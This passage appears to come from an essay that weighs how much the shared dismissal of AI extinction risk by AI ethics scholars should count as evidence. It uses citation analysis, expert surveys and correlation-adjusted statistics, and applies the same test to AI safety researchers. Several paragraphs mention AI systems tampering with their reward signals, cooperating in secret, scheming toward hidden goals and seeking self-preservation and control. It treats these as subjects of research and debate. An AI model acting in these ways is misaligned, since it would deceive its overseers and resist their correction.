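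Other subjects appeared almost entirely in one field's papers. Ethics papers covered algorithmic management of workers, data collection without consent, and people's inability to appeal automated decisions. Safety papers covered agents that tamper with their own reward signals, AI systems that secretly cooperate, and AI that improves itself. Words about catastrophe also appeared mainly in the safety papers.

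If papers at the field's two main conferences rarely discuss self-improving AI or catastrophe, even to reject the idea, then most scholars who dismiss extinction risk either worked out their reasons elsewhere or took them from other sources. However, a paper can discuss a subject that its abstract leaves out. The lack of discussion also fits the suggestion that most of these scholars never judged the probability of extinction at all.

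The two sets of abstracts have become more alike, mainly because safety papers have moved towards ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may have caused part of this, since these tools make scientific prose more uniform.

Neither study can show where anyone's view of extinction came from. Two scholars who have never worked together might both publish on biased hiring software and both think superintelligence is a fantasy. One might have decided this after testing chatbots in 2019, and the other after reading an essay in 2023. They would look the same in both studies, although an outsider should treat their opinions differently. Some researchers have started to study the AI safety community as sociologists would, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say there is no equivalent work on AI ethics.

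### Six texts and their sources

We can learn more about influence by examining which sources a text uses, what it takes from each and what it adds. The six texts below, all from 2024 to 2026, criticize either AGI or talk of extinction. They illustrate the method but are not a representative sample, because a search for critiques of AGI is likely to find texts that share the vocabulary of the famous ones. The proportions among these six therefore cannot be generalized.

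Two of the papers share three authors. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) examines what people assume when they define AGI. The same three then joined thirteen others to write *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025), which urges the field to choose more specific goals.

Two more papers are about Silicon Valley. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) is mainly about investors. In *The Digital Tech Broligarchy’s Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* (2026), the literary scholars Boucher and McAvan ask why libertarian billionaires love the novels of Iain M. Banks, a socialist.

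*Disabling Intelligences* (Quinn, 2026) reviews a book of the same title by Rua Williams, a computing scholar at Purdue University. Williams connects today's AI projects to eugenic ideas about whose minds have worth. The last text, *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), disputes the evidence for existential risk.

| Text | Sources | What it takes from them | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Unsocial Intelligence* | Philosophers and psychologists on human intelligence; Gebru and Torres | Calling something intelligent involves a value judgment; it cites Gebru and Torres only to criticize them | A classification of AGI definitions by the values they assume |
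| Blili-Hamelin and colleagues | Gebru and Torres; Bender and colleagues; many others | A universal system is hard to test; chasing benchmark scores is bad practice | Six "traps" that lead researchers to choose poor goals |
| Belsunces Gonçalves | Barbrook and Cameron; Torres; Gebru and Torres; scholars of hype such as van Lente | Silicon Valley has an ideology; longtermism excuses suffering today; hype attracts money | "Deep hype", whose promises lie too far ahead for anyone to check |
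| Boucher and McAvan | Barbrook and Cameron; Gebru and Torres | Silicon Valley has an ideology, and TESCREAL is its latest form | A reading of Banks's novels as a justification for doing harm now for the sake of a later utopia |
| Quinn, on Williams | Disability studies; STS; Ruha Benjamin; Anita Say Chan | Ways to resist harmful systems | An argument from disabled people's experience |
| *Humanity in the Age of AI* | I. J. Good and Nick Bostrom, as opponents; McWilliams | The claims it disputes; AI investment is a bubble | Sixty years without the predicted evidence should make people more skeptical |

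Four of the six cite Gebru and Torres, but they depend on them to different degrees. Without Gebru and Torres and *The Californian Ideology*, Boucher and McAvan would lose their account of what Silicon Valley believes but keep their reading of Banks. Belsunces Gonçalves would lose some political labels but keep an analysis of investors that draws more on older research on hype. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would lose hardly anything, because they support each trap with several other sources.

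*Unsocial Intelligence* relies least on Gebru and Torres's paper. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart name Gebru and Torres among skeptics who risk treating their target as more uniform than it is. If we measured influence by counting citations, this criticism would count as influence.

A count would also miss connections that matter. Margaret Mitchell co-wrote both *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* and *Stochastic Parrots*, so the agreement between the two papers is only partly independent. Belsunces Gonçalves supports the claim that AGI is a contested term with the same six references, in the same order, that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues had given on their first page. Both papers also quote the same United Nations warning about hype. Belsunces Gonçalves cites the earlier paper in the same sentence as the six references, so this looks like the ordinary practice of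 following up a useful source. Still, one paper's citation of Gebru and Torres may have come from the other. This dependence does little to weaken the claim that AGI is contested, since anyone can confirm that people define the term differently.

Williams's argument resembles Gebru and Torres's, because both trace current AI projects to eugenics. Quinn's review doesn't mention Gebru or Torres, but reviews leave out most of a book's sources. Williams could have learned the argument from them, from Chan or from disability studies, which has its own long history of writing about eugenics.

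Only *Humanity in the Age of AI* tries to judge how plausible catastrophe is, and its main argument draws little on the critics of Silicon Valley. It responds to the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 prediction that an "ultraintelligent" machine would design still better machines and leave human intelligence far behind. The paper argues that neither runaway self-improvement nor machines that scheme against people had appeared by December 2025, and calls for "a Bayesian update toward skepticism" about near-term catastrophe.

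The size of that update depends on how likely the signs were to appear by 2025 if the danger were real. Someone who had put that chance at 20 percent should multiply the odds of danger by only 0.8. Most of the sixty years also provide little evidence, because computers in 1975 or 1995 were far too weak to do what Good described, whether or not he was right. A shorter record of failure by powerful systems would be better evidence. Still, the argument is about machines and new evidence could overturn it, so a scholar who relies on it has a reason to keep checking.

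### Whether people have examined the opposing case

Agreement is stronger evidence when the people who agree have considered the best opposing argument. Nobody has tested whether AI ethics scholars have done so, but Severin Field asked AI experts how well they knew the ideas behind the fear of extinction. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and received 111 responses. Field did not seek out ethics scholars.

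One of the ideas was instrumental convergence, the prediction that an AI with almost any goal will try to protect itself and acquire resources, because both help it reach the goal. Sixty-three percent of the experts had never heard of this idea or had only heard the name. Another 21 percent knew it well or fairly well, but the paper's abstract wrongly gives that figure as the share who had heard of it at all. A third of the experts had never heard of the alignment problem or had only heard the name.

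People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity with the idea accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in their answers. Some of that correlation may come from the safety researchers, about a tenth of the group, who knew these ideas best and worried most.

People can also know an idea without knowing its name. Few respondents were familiar with instrumental convergence, but 51 percent agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives towards self-preservation and control, which is much the same prediction.

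Field then randomly assigned each person one of four short readings, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell's case for worrying about AI and a news article that didn't mention extinction. Opinions hardly changed, whichever text people read. If the experts had been skeptical mainly because they had never encountered the arguments, Russell's should have changed more minds. But a single short passage is a weak test, and only 87 people reached the final third of the survey.

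The experts are also hard to sort into believers and skeptics. Seventy-seven percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that these risks are generally overstated. These figures add up to 120 percent, so at least 20 percent of the experts must have agreed with both statements.

The critical texts vary in how closely they engage with the opposing case. *Humanity in the Age of AI* argues against Good and Bostrom by name. *Unsocial Intelligence* quotes the 2023 extinction statement as an example of people negotiating over values and goals. That may be a fair description of what the signers were doing, but it can be given without asking whether their warning is true.

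### The same sources, a different verdict

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who helped map the two fields, uses much of the same literature as the critics and takes existential risk seriously. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. In the usual "decisive" story, a superintelligent system causes a sudden disaster. In the "accumulative" story, many smaller harms weaken society over the years until a further shock causes a collapse it can't recover from.

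Kasirzadeh imagines the world in 2040. Fake evidence is so common that rational public debate has become almost impossible. Criminals take over household devices and use them to attack power grids. Governments have expanded surveillance, people resist it, and governments respond with more. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. People might cope with any one of these problems, but each makes the others worse.

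AI ethics scholars study these harms. Kasirzadeh cites *Stochastic Parrots* for the risks of language models, and Joy Buolamwini and Gebru's audit for discrimination. Geoffrey Hinton told CNN in 2023 that Gebru's concerns were different from his and not "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh's argument implies that Hinton may be wrong about this, and that critics who treat existential risk as a distraction from present harms overlook where those harms could lead.

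The argument shows that such a collapse is possible but does not estimate how likely it is. The hardest claim to establish is that society could not recover, since people have rebuilt after disasters as severe as the Black Death. Kasirzadeh also uses "existential" in the broad sense, so a scholar could accept the whole argument and still doubt that AI will kill everyone.

Even so, someone who knew only that Kasirzadeh works on AI ethics and cites *Stochastic Parrots* would probably have guessed wrong about her view of extinction risk. The computer scientist Shiri Dori-Hacohen is another example. In 2022 she co-wrote a paper that Kasirzadeh lists among work that addresses existential risk without necessarily assuming a sudden takeover. In 2025 she co-wrote a paper urging researchers to stop treating AGI as their north-star goal.

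These cases show that scholars with a shared background can reach different views on extinction risk, but not how often they do. If 95 of every 100 scholars who cite *Stochastic Parrots* dismissed extinction risk, Kasirzadeh would be one of the other five, and citing the paper would still predict dismissal very well. Nobody has counted how many of the scholars who cite it dismiss the risk.

One expert in Field's survey gave an answer that resembles Kasirzadeh's theory. The expert wrote that the top misconception about catastrophic risk is that it "stems from rogue AI, and not slow structural harms to society that accumulate". The expert may have read Kasirzadeh's paper or reached the same idea independently.

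### A study that could settle the question

A research team could find out how much these scholars share by combining dated statements, citations and interviews. It could build a list of scholars from Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's public dataset and add others from science and technology studies. It should then choose people from the list at random, regardless of their views on extinction. With answers from 200 people, it could estimate, to within about seven percentage points, what share dismiss the risk as false and what share object only to its priority or framing.

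For each scholar, the team would build a timeline of statements about AGI and extinction. It would show, for example, whether scholars who cite Gebru and Torres's 2024 paper were already arguing that nobody can properly test a general system. The team would have to search interviews, talks and old posts as well as academic papers, because *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* found few scholarly publications that argue systematically against the risk. Different team members should record what each scholar said and what each had read, so that knowing what a scholar had read could not affect how they classified that scholar's views.

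The team would trace citations as in the six examples, recording whether each text cites a source and what it takes from that source. Repeated mistakes would be especially helpful, because correct information could have come from anywhere. For example, Belsunces Gonçalves writes that the pause letter came out six days after Sam Altman testified to the Senate in May 2023, but it came out almost two months before his testimony. A later paper that repeated this error would very probably have taken it from Belsunces Gonçalves, directly or through someone else.

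*Studying People to Study AI* offers a model for the interviews. It surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics about their use of human subjects and then interviewed 17 of them. One author drafted themes for analyzing the interviews, and two others refined them by coding the material independently. The paper points out that publications can't show why people chose their methods, and the same is true of why people hold their opinions. But the interviewees volunteered and were probably more interested in the topic than most. A study of extinction risk should invite people at random and promise anonymity, so that scholars with private doubts would be more willing to admit them.

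Interviewers should ask for each scholar's best argument before mentioning any critic, because a name might prompt a familiar answer. They should also ask scholars to explain the strongest case for extinction risk in their own words, which is a better test than asking whether they recognize a term. They should then ask what evidence would change the scholars' minds.

To learn whether the scholars tend to make the same mistakes, the team could ask them for forecasts that can soon be checked, such as how AI will perform on particular tasks within a year. It should ask AI safety researchers the same questions for comparison. If scholars who had read the same critiques made the same mistakes, while scholars who hadn't read them made different ones, an outsider would have good reason to suspect that the first group's views on extinction share errors too.

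## How far to discount the agreement, and whether the same discount applies to those who warn

Until somebody runs a study of that kind, nobody can say how much weight the scholars' agreement deserves. An outsider can still work out how the answer changes under different assumptions, some of which matter far more than others. The calculations below use invented probabilities and correlations for both the scholars and the people who warn of extinction.

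### Twenty opinions or three

Suppose a scholar has a 90 percent chance of dismissing extinction risk if the risk is negligible and a 60 percent chance if it is serious. A dismissal is then 1.5 times as likely if the risk is negligible. An outsider who starts at even odds and hears one dismissal should move to odds of 1.5 to 1 that the risk is negligible, or 60 percent confidence.

If twenty scholars dismiss the risk independently, the outsider multiplies the odds by 1.5 twenty times:

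1.5²⁰ ≈ 3,325

That is 99.97 percent confidence. If the twenty depend on one another so heavily that they carry the weight of three people, the odds are only

1.5³ ≈ 3.4

or 77 percent. The first result practically settles the matter. The second leaves nearly a one in four chance that the risk is serious, and most governments would act on that.

The calculation assumes that all twenty scholars the outsider asked dismissed the risk. Suppose instead that sixteen did and four took it seriously. A scholar takes the risk seriously 10 percent of the time if it is negligible and 40 percent of the time if it is serious, so each of the four divides the odds that it is negligible by four. Even with complete independence, those odds fall from 3,325 to 1 to about 2.6 to 1. An outsider who hears only from scholars who dismiss the risk, because those are the ones who write essays about it, could therefore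 greatly overestimate the odds that it is negligible, even if the scholars reached their views independently.

### The effective number

The weight of three in the example can come from a formula that survey statisticians use. Neighbors tend to give similar answers, so a thousand interviews on ten streets provide less information than a thousand across a whole country. How much less depends on ρ (rho), the correlation between any two people's errors. It is 0 when one person's mistake gives no clue about whether another has made one, and 1 when they always go wrong together.

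When n people each estimate something with the same variance σ², the average of their estimates has variance

σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n

The average of m independent estimates has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number:

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Correlation between errors (ρ) | 20 people count as | 200 people count as | Most that any number can count as |
|---|---|---|---|
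| 0 | 20 | 200 | No limit |
| 0.01 | 16.8 | 66.9 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 10.3 | 18.3 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 9.6 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

With a correlation of 0.3, going from 20 people to 200 adds about a third of one independent opinion. The last column is 1/ρ, which the effective number approaches but never passes. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, likewise showed that dependent sources are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the value of each further source can fall very quickly.

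Agreement from one person outside the group can therefore add more evidence than agreement from many more people inside it. If 20 scholars whose views have a correlation of 0.3 count as three independent people, adding a completely independent person who agrees with them brings the total to four. Adding 180 more scholars like the first 20 instead would bring it to only 3.3.

The table also affects the argument that most AI ethics scholars never judged the probability of extinction. Suppose only 300 of 1,000 scholars have judged it. If their errors are independent, leaving out the other 700 removes most of the apparent evidence. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, leaving out the 700 hardly matters, because 1,000 people and 300 people both count as 3.3 independent opinions.

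How far to discount the agreement depends almost entirely on ρ. With 200 scholars, a correlation of 0.05 gives odds of about 1,600 to 1 that the risk is negligible, and a correlation of 0.3 gives odds of less than 4 to 1. Nobody could tell those two correlations apart by reading the scholars' essays, and nobody has measured ρ for AI ethics scholars.

Researchers have measured the effective number of independent judges for AI models that grade other models' work, because there they can use questions with known answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine models from seven families carried the weight of about two, and that the panel did not meaningfully outperform its best member. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes a panel of 21 AI judges for product data in online shops, with an average correlation of 0.36. Pairs from the same family of models had a correlation of 0.53, compared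 with 0.34 for pairs from different families. The 21 counted as about 2.6 judges, but the panel did outperform each of its members, so a group with a low effective number can still be useful.

These figures show that a measurement of correlation has to hold the truth fixed, as Barnett's definition of independence does. Otherwise, as *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) explains, an accurate model will seem to have highly correlated judgments. The figures don't measure how alike human scholars are. Nobody can check forecasts of extinction against the truth, so any value of ρ has to come from other forecasts or from guesswork.

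### Why the formula is only approximate

The formula concerns the variance of an average, while the odds calculation concerns how likely a set of yes-or-no opinions is. Raising 1.5 to the power of the effective number is a rough way to connect them, and agreement within two groups that have the same correlation can still warrant very different odds.

Take twenty scholars who all dismiss the risk, with a correlation of 0.3 and the same 90 and 60 percent chances as before. The formula suggests odds of about 3.4 to 1. Now suppose the correlation arises in one of these two ways:

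- There is a 30 percent chance that all twenty repeat a single person's opinion and a 70 percent chance that they all decide alone. The exact odds are about 2 to 1, because unanimity is itself a sign that they were copying.
- Each scholar separately has a 55 percent chance of copying one opinion leader and otherwise decides alone. The exact odds are about 32 to 1, because about nine of the twenty probably decided for themselves and still agreed.

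The second case is a version of what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes as a classic model of dependent voters. It is probably closer to an academic field, where some people repeat a famous critic and others think for themselves. An outsider who applied the formula to such a field would discount the agreement too heavily. The formula shows how quickly the number of people who agree loses weight as evidence, but it can't give a precise probability.

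### What a larger majority cannot fix

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet argued that if every voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and their votes are independent, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the group grows. If 100,000 independent voters are each right 51 percent of the time, the majority will be wrong in about one of every eight billion decisions.

Real majorities are less reliable than this, and Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) explain why in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*. They imagine a government that asks its economic advisers in late 2007 whether a recession is coming. The advisers do not communicate with one another, but they all read the same published figures, which make the banks look healthier than they are, and interpret them with the same mistaken theory. Most reasonable economists would then give the wrong answer, and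 consulting more of them would not help.

The figures and the theory are common causes, meaning they influence more than one person's opinion. Dietrich and Spiekermann treat votes as independent only after holding all the common causes fixed. Each voter is then likely to be right on easy problems and likely to be wrong on difficult ones, where the shared evidence is misleading. A large majority is therefore almost certainly right on the easy problems and almost certainly wrong on the difficult ones. If 80 percent of the problems are easy and 20 percent are difficult, the majority's reliability approaches 80 percent as the number of voters grows.

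Dietrich and List (2004) had already proved a similar result for juries in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*. As a jury grows, its chance of being right approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading. If a conviction requires more certainty than that, no jury is large enough to provide it.

Suppose that the AI ethics scholars who dismiss extinction risk all reason well from the same evidence, such as the failures of language models in 2021. If there is an 80 percent chance that this evidence points the right way, an outsider who starts at even odds can become at most 80 percent sure that the scholars are right, however many of them agree. Someone who wanted to be 99 percent sure before ignoring the danger would need different evidence, such as tests of the newest systems.

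A large group can do worse than one person. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe advisers who are right 99 percent of the time on easy problems and 49 percent of the time on difficult ones, with equal numbers of each. A single adviser is right 74 percent of the time. The majority of a very large group gets nearly every easy problem right and nearly every difficult one wrong, so it is right only about half the time. Larger groups do better than smaller ones, though they remain fallible, if people are at least as likely to beat a coin toss by any given margin as to fall short of it by the same margin. The example breaks this condition because the advisers are right 49 percent of the time on half the problems and 51 percent of the time on none. Nobody knows whether forecasting extinction is the sort of problem on which experts do worse than a coin toss.

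The effective number also doesn't account for Wright's point that people can become more reliable by sharing what they know. Suppose scholars who had read each other's work were twice as likely to dismiss a risk when it was negligible as when it was serious, instead of 1.5 times as likely. Three effective opinions would then give odds of 8 to 1 instead of 3.4 to 1.

### The same test for the people who warn

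Many of the people who warn of extinction also share teachers, friends and favorite books. According to Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues argue that several overlapping groups have merged into one "AI safety epistemic community", which has its own ways of producing and passing on knowledge. They studied web forums, career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions, and concluded that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. A student might read about the idea of extinction risk on a forum, get career advice from people who accept it, and then enter a competition judged by those same people.

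Organizations inside the community describe their own influence in similar terms. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* estimates that the number of people working full time on risks from advanced AI grew from a few dozen in 2017 to over a thousand by 2025, and credits much of the growth to recruiting and training. A staff member at Coefficient Giving, a large funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, writes in *the case for ai safety capacity building work* that such efforts have had "large and predictable effects" on people who now work in the field. If those effects extend to people's opinions about the risks, their opinions should count for less. But a training program can change a person's career without changing their mind, and many applicants may have been worried before they applied.

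Counting the researchers who warn of extinction is also a problem because people seldom devote their careers to preventing a disaster they consider impossible. An outsider could therefore predict, without a survey, that most AI safety researchers worry about AI.

Some of the criticism comes from a publication with close ties to the AI safety community. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* discloses that Coefficient Giving is the publication's main funder. It reports that a small circle of donors pays for much of the research and many of the training programs. In the San Francisco Bay Area, funders, researchers and company staff are often friends, housemates or partners. David Krueger has written that when safety researchers outside universities are asked why they don't publish in the usual academic venues, they often answer that everyone they want to talk to already works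 with them.

Transformer also quotes a paper that raises concerns about research on "scheming", in which AI systems appear to pursue hidden goals. The paper says that most of the studies reporting it come from a small, overlapping set of authors who already expected superintelligence soon. It compares them to the researchers who thought they had taught apes language in the 1970s. If these studies are flawed, they could mislead everyone who relies on them, much as the banks' figures misled the economists.

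Safety researchers don't often have others check their results either. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its central claim. Navaie alone classified the papers, and ten are too few to establish how common such checks are. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from zero to 28 percent. The papers were also about particular methods, not how likely extinction is. Nine of the ten did discuss their own limitations in some detail.

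There is also evidence that those who warn think independently. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) reports that 17 interviews with AI safety experts revealed more opposition to the community's standard views than expected, and a field more divided on important questions than outsiders may think. This shows only that the experts don't copy all their views, since two people who disagree about how AI might cause a catastrophe can both have learned to fear one from Bostrom. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio made their names in machine learning, not through the community's training programs, and Norbert Wiener was worried about machines in 1960, decades before the community existed. Like Dreyfus and Weizenbaum on the other side, they show only that someone could reach the view alone.

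It is hard to say which group's members form their views less independently. In Roytburg and Miller's network, safety researchers had closer co-authorship ties than ethics scholars. But the people who warn also include company employees, professors and politicians, who may have less in common with one another than the safety researchers do. Nobody has measured how correlated the errors are within either group.

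### When both sides shrink, and when only one does

Suppose 200 scholars dismiss extinction risk as false and 400 experts warn that it is serious. Suppose each person is 1.5 times as likely to hold their view if it is true as if it is false, and the two groups' errors are independent of each other. If the outsider starts at even odds, they can subtract the smaller effective number from the larger and raise 1.5 to the power of the difference. The result is the odds that the group with the larger effective number is right.

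| ρ among those who dismiss | ρ among those who warn | Effective numbers (dismiss, warn) | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 200, 400 | More than 10³⁵ to 1 that the risk is serious |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 18.3, 19.1 | 1.4 to 1 that the risk is serious |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.3, 3.3 | Even |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 3.3, 19.1 | 600 to 1 that the risk is serious |
| 0.05 | 0.3 | 18.3, 3.3 | 430 to 1 that the risk is negligible |

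If the correlation within each group is 0.3, having twice as many experts gives those who warn almost no advantage. The outsider is back at even odds, as in Barnett's chicken example, and has to look at the arguments. If both correlations are 0.05, the larger group has only a slight advantage.

If we discount only one group's agreement, the other group's view wins overwhelmingly. Someone who calls AI ethics scholars an echo chamber but treats AI safety researchers as independent thinkers can get odds of 600 to 1 in favor of danger. Someone who assumes the opposite can get odds of 430 to 1 against it from the same 600 people, though neither has learned anything about AI.

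A one-sided discount may still be correct, since opinions in one community may be less independent than in the other. But whoever applies one should have compared both groups by the same standard. Someone who traces the citations of Gebru and Torres should also check how independent the 350 signatures on the extinction statement are, and someone who maps the funding of AI safety should do the same for the signatures on a letter from AI ethics scholars. People are likely to notice shared influences sooner among those they disagree with, because their own side's influences look to them like ordinary knowledge.

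The table also leaves out influences the two groups share. If both judge AI largely from what companies choose to publish, a misleading announcement could distort both groups' judgments. It might push them in opposite directions, with one group believing the announcement and the other dismissing it as hype, so the outsider couldn't correct for it by averaging their views.

### A discount takes away support and adds nothing against

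People who copied an opinion shouldn't be counted separately, but their copying isn't evidence that the opinion is wrong. Suppose Mulligan's three horse bettors are each 80 percent confident that the same horse will win, and the first two use the same method. The second bettor's agreement should leave the first bettor's confidence at 80 percent, and it gives no reason to bet on another horse. A formula that wrongly treated the two as independent would raise that confidence to 94 percent. Agreement from the third bettor, who uses a different method, should raise the first bettor's confidence, to 92 percent with Mulligan's numbers.

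Discounting the scholars' agreement can raise an outsider's estimate of the chance that extinction risk is serious, but only back to what it was before the outsider heard from them. Suppose that estimate starts at 5 percent. After twenty dismissals that seem independent, it falls to about 0.002 percent. If the outsider then learns that nineteen of the scholars copied the twentieth, only one dismissal counts, and the estimate rises to 3.4 percent. It stays below 5 percent because the twentieth scholar's opinion is still some evidence that the risk is negligible. If that scholar turns out to have been guessing, the estimate returns to 5 percent.

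The same holds for warnings. An outsider who decides that 400 experts got their fear from one book should go back to the view he or she held before hearing from them, though the book may still be right.

An investigation would have to find something besides copying to move the outsider past the starting point. For instance, it might find that most scholars who had checked the arguments for themselves ended up worried, while those who had copied dismissed the risk. The opinions of the scholars who checked would then be evidence of danger.
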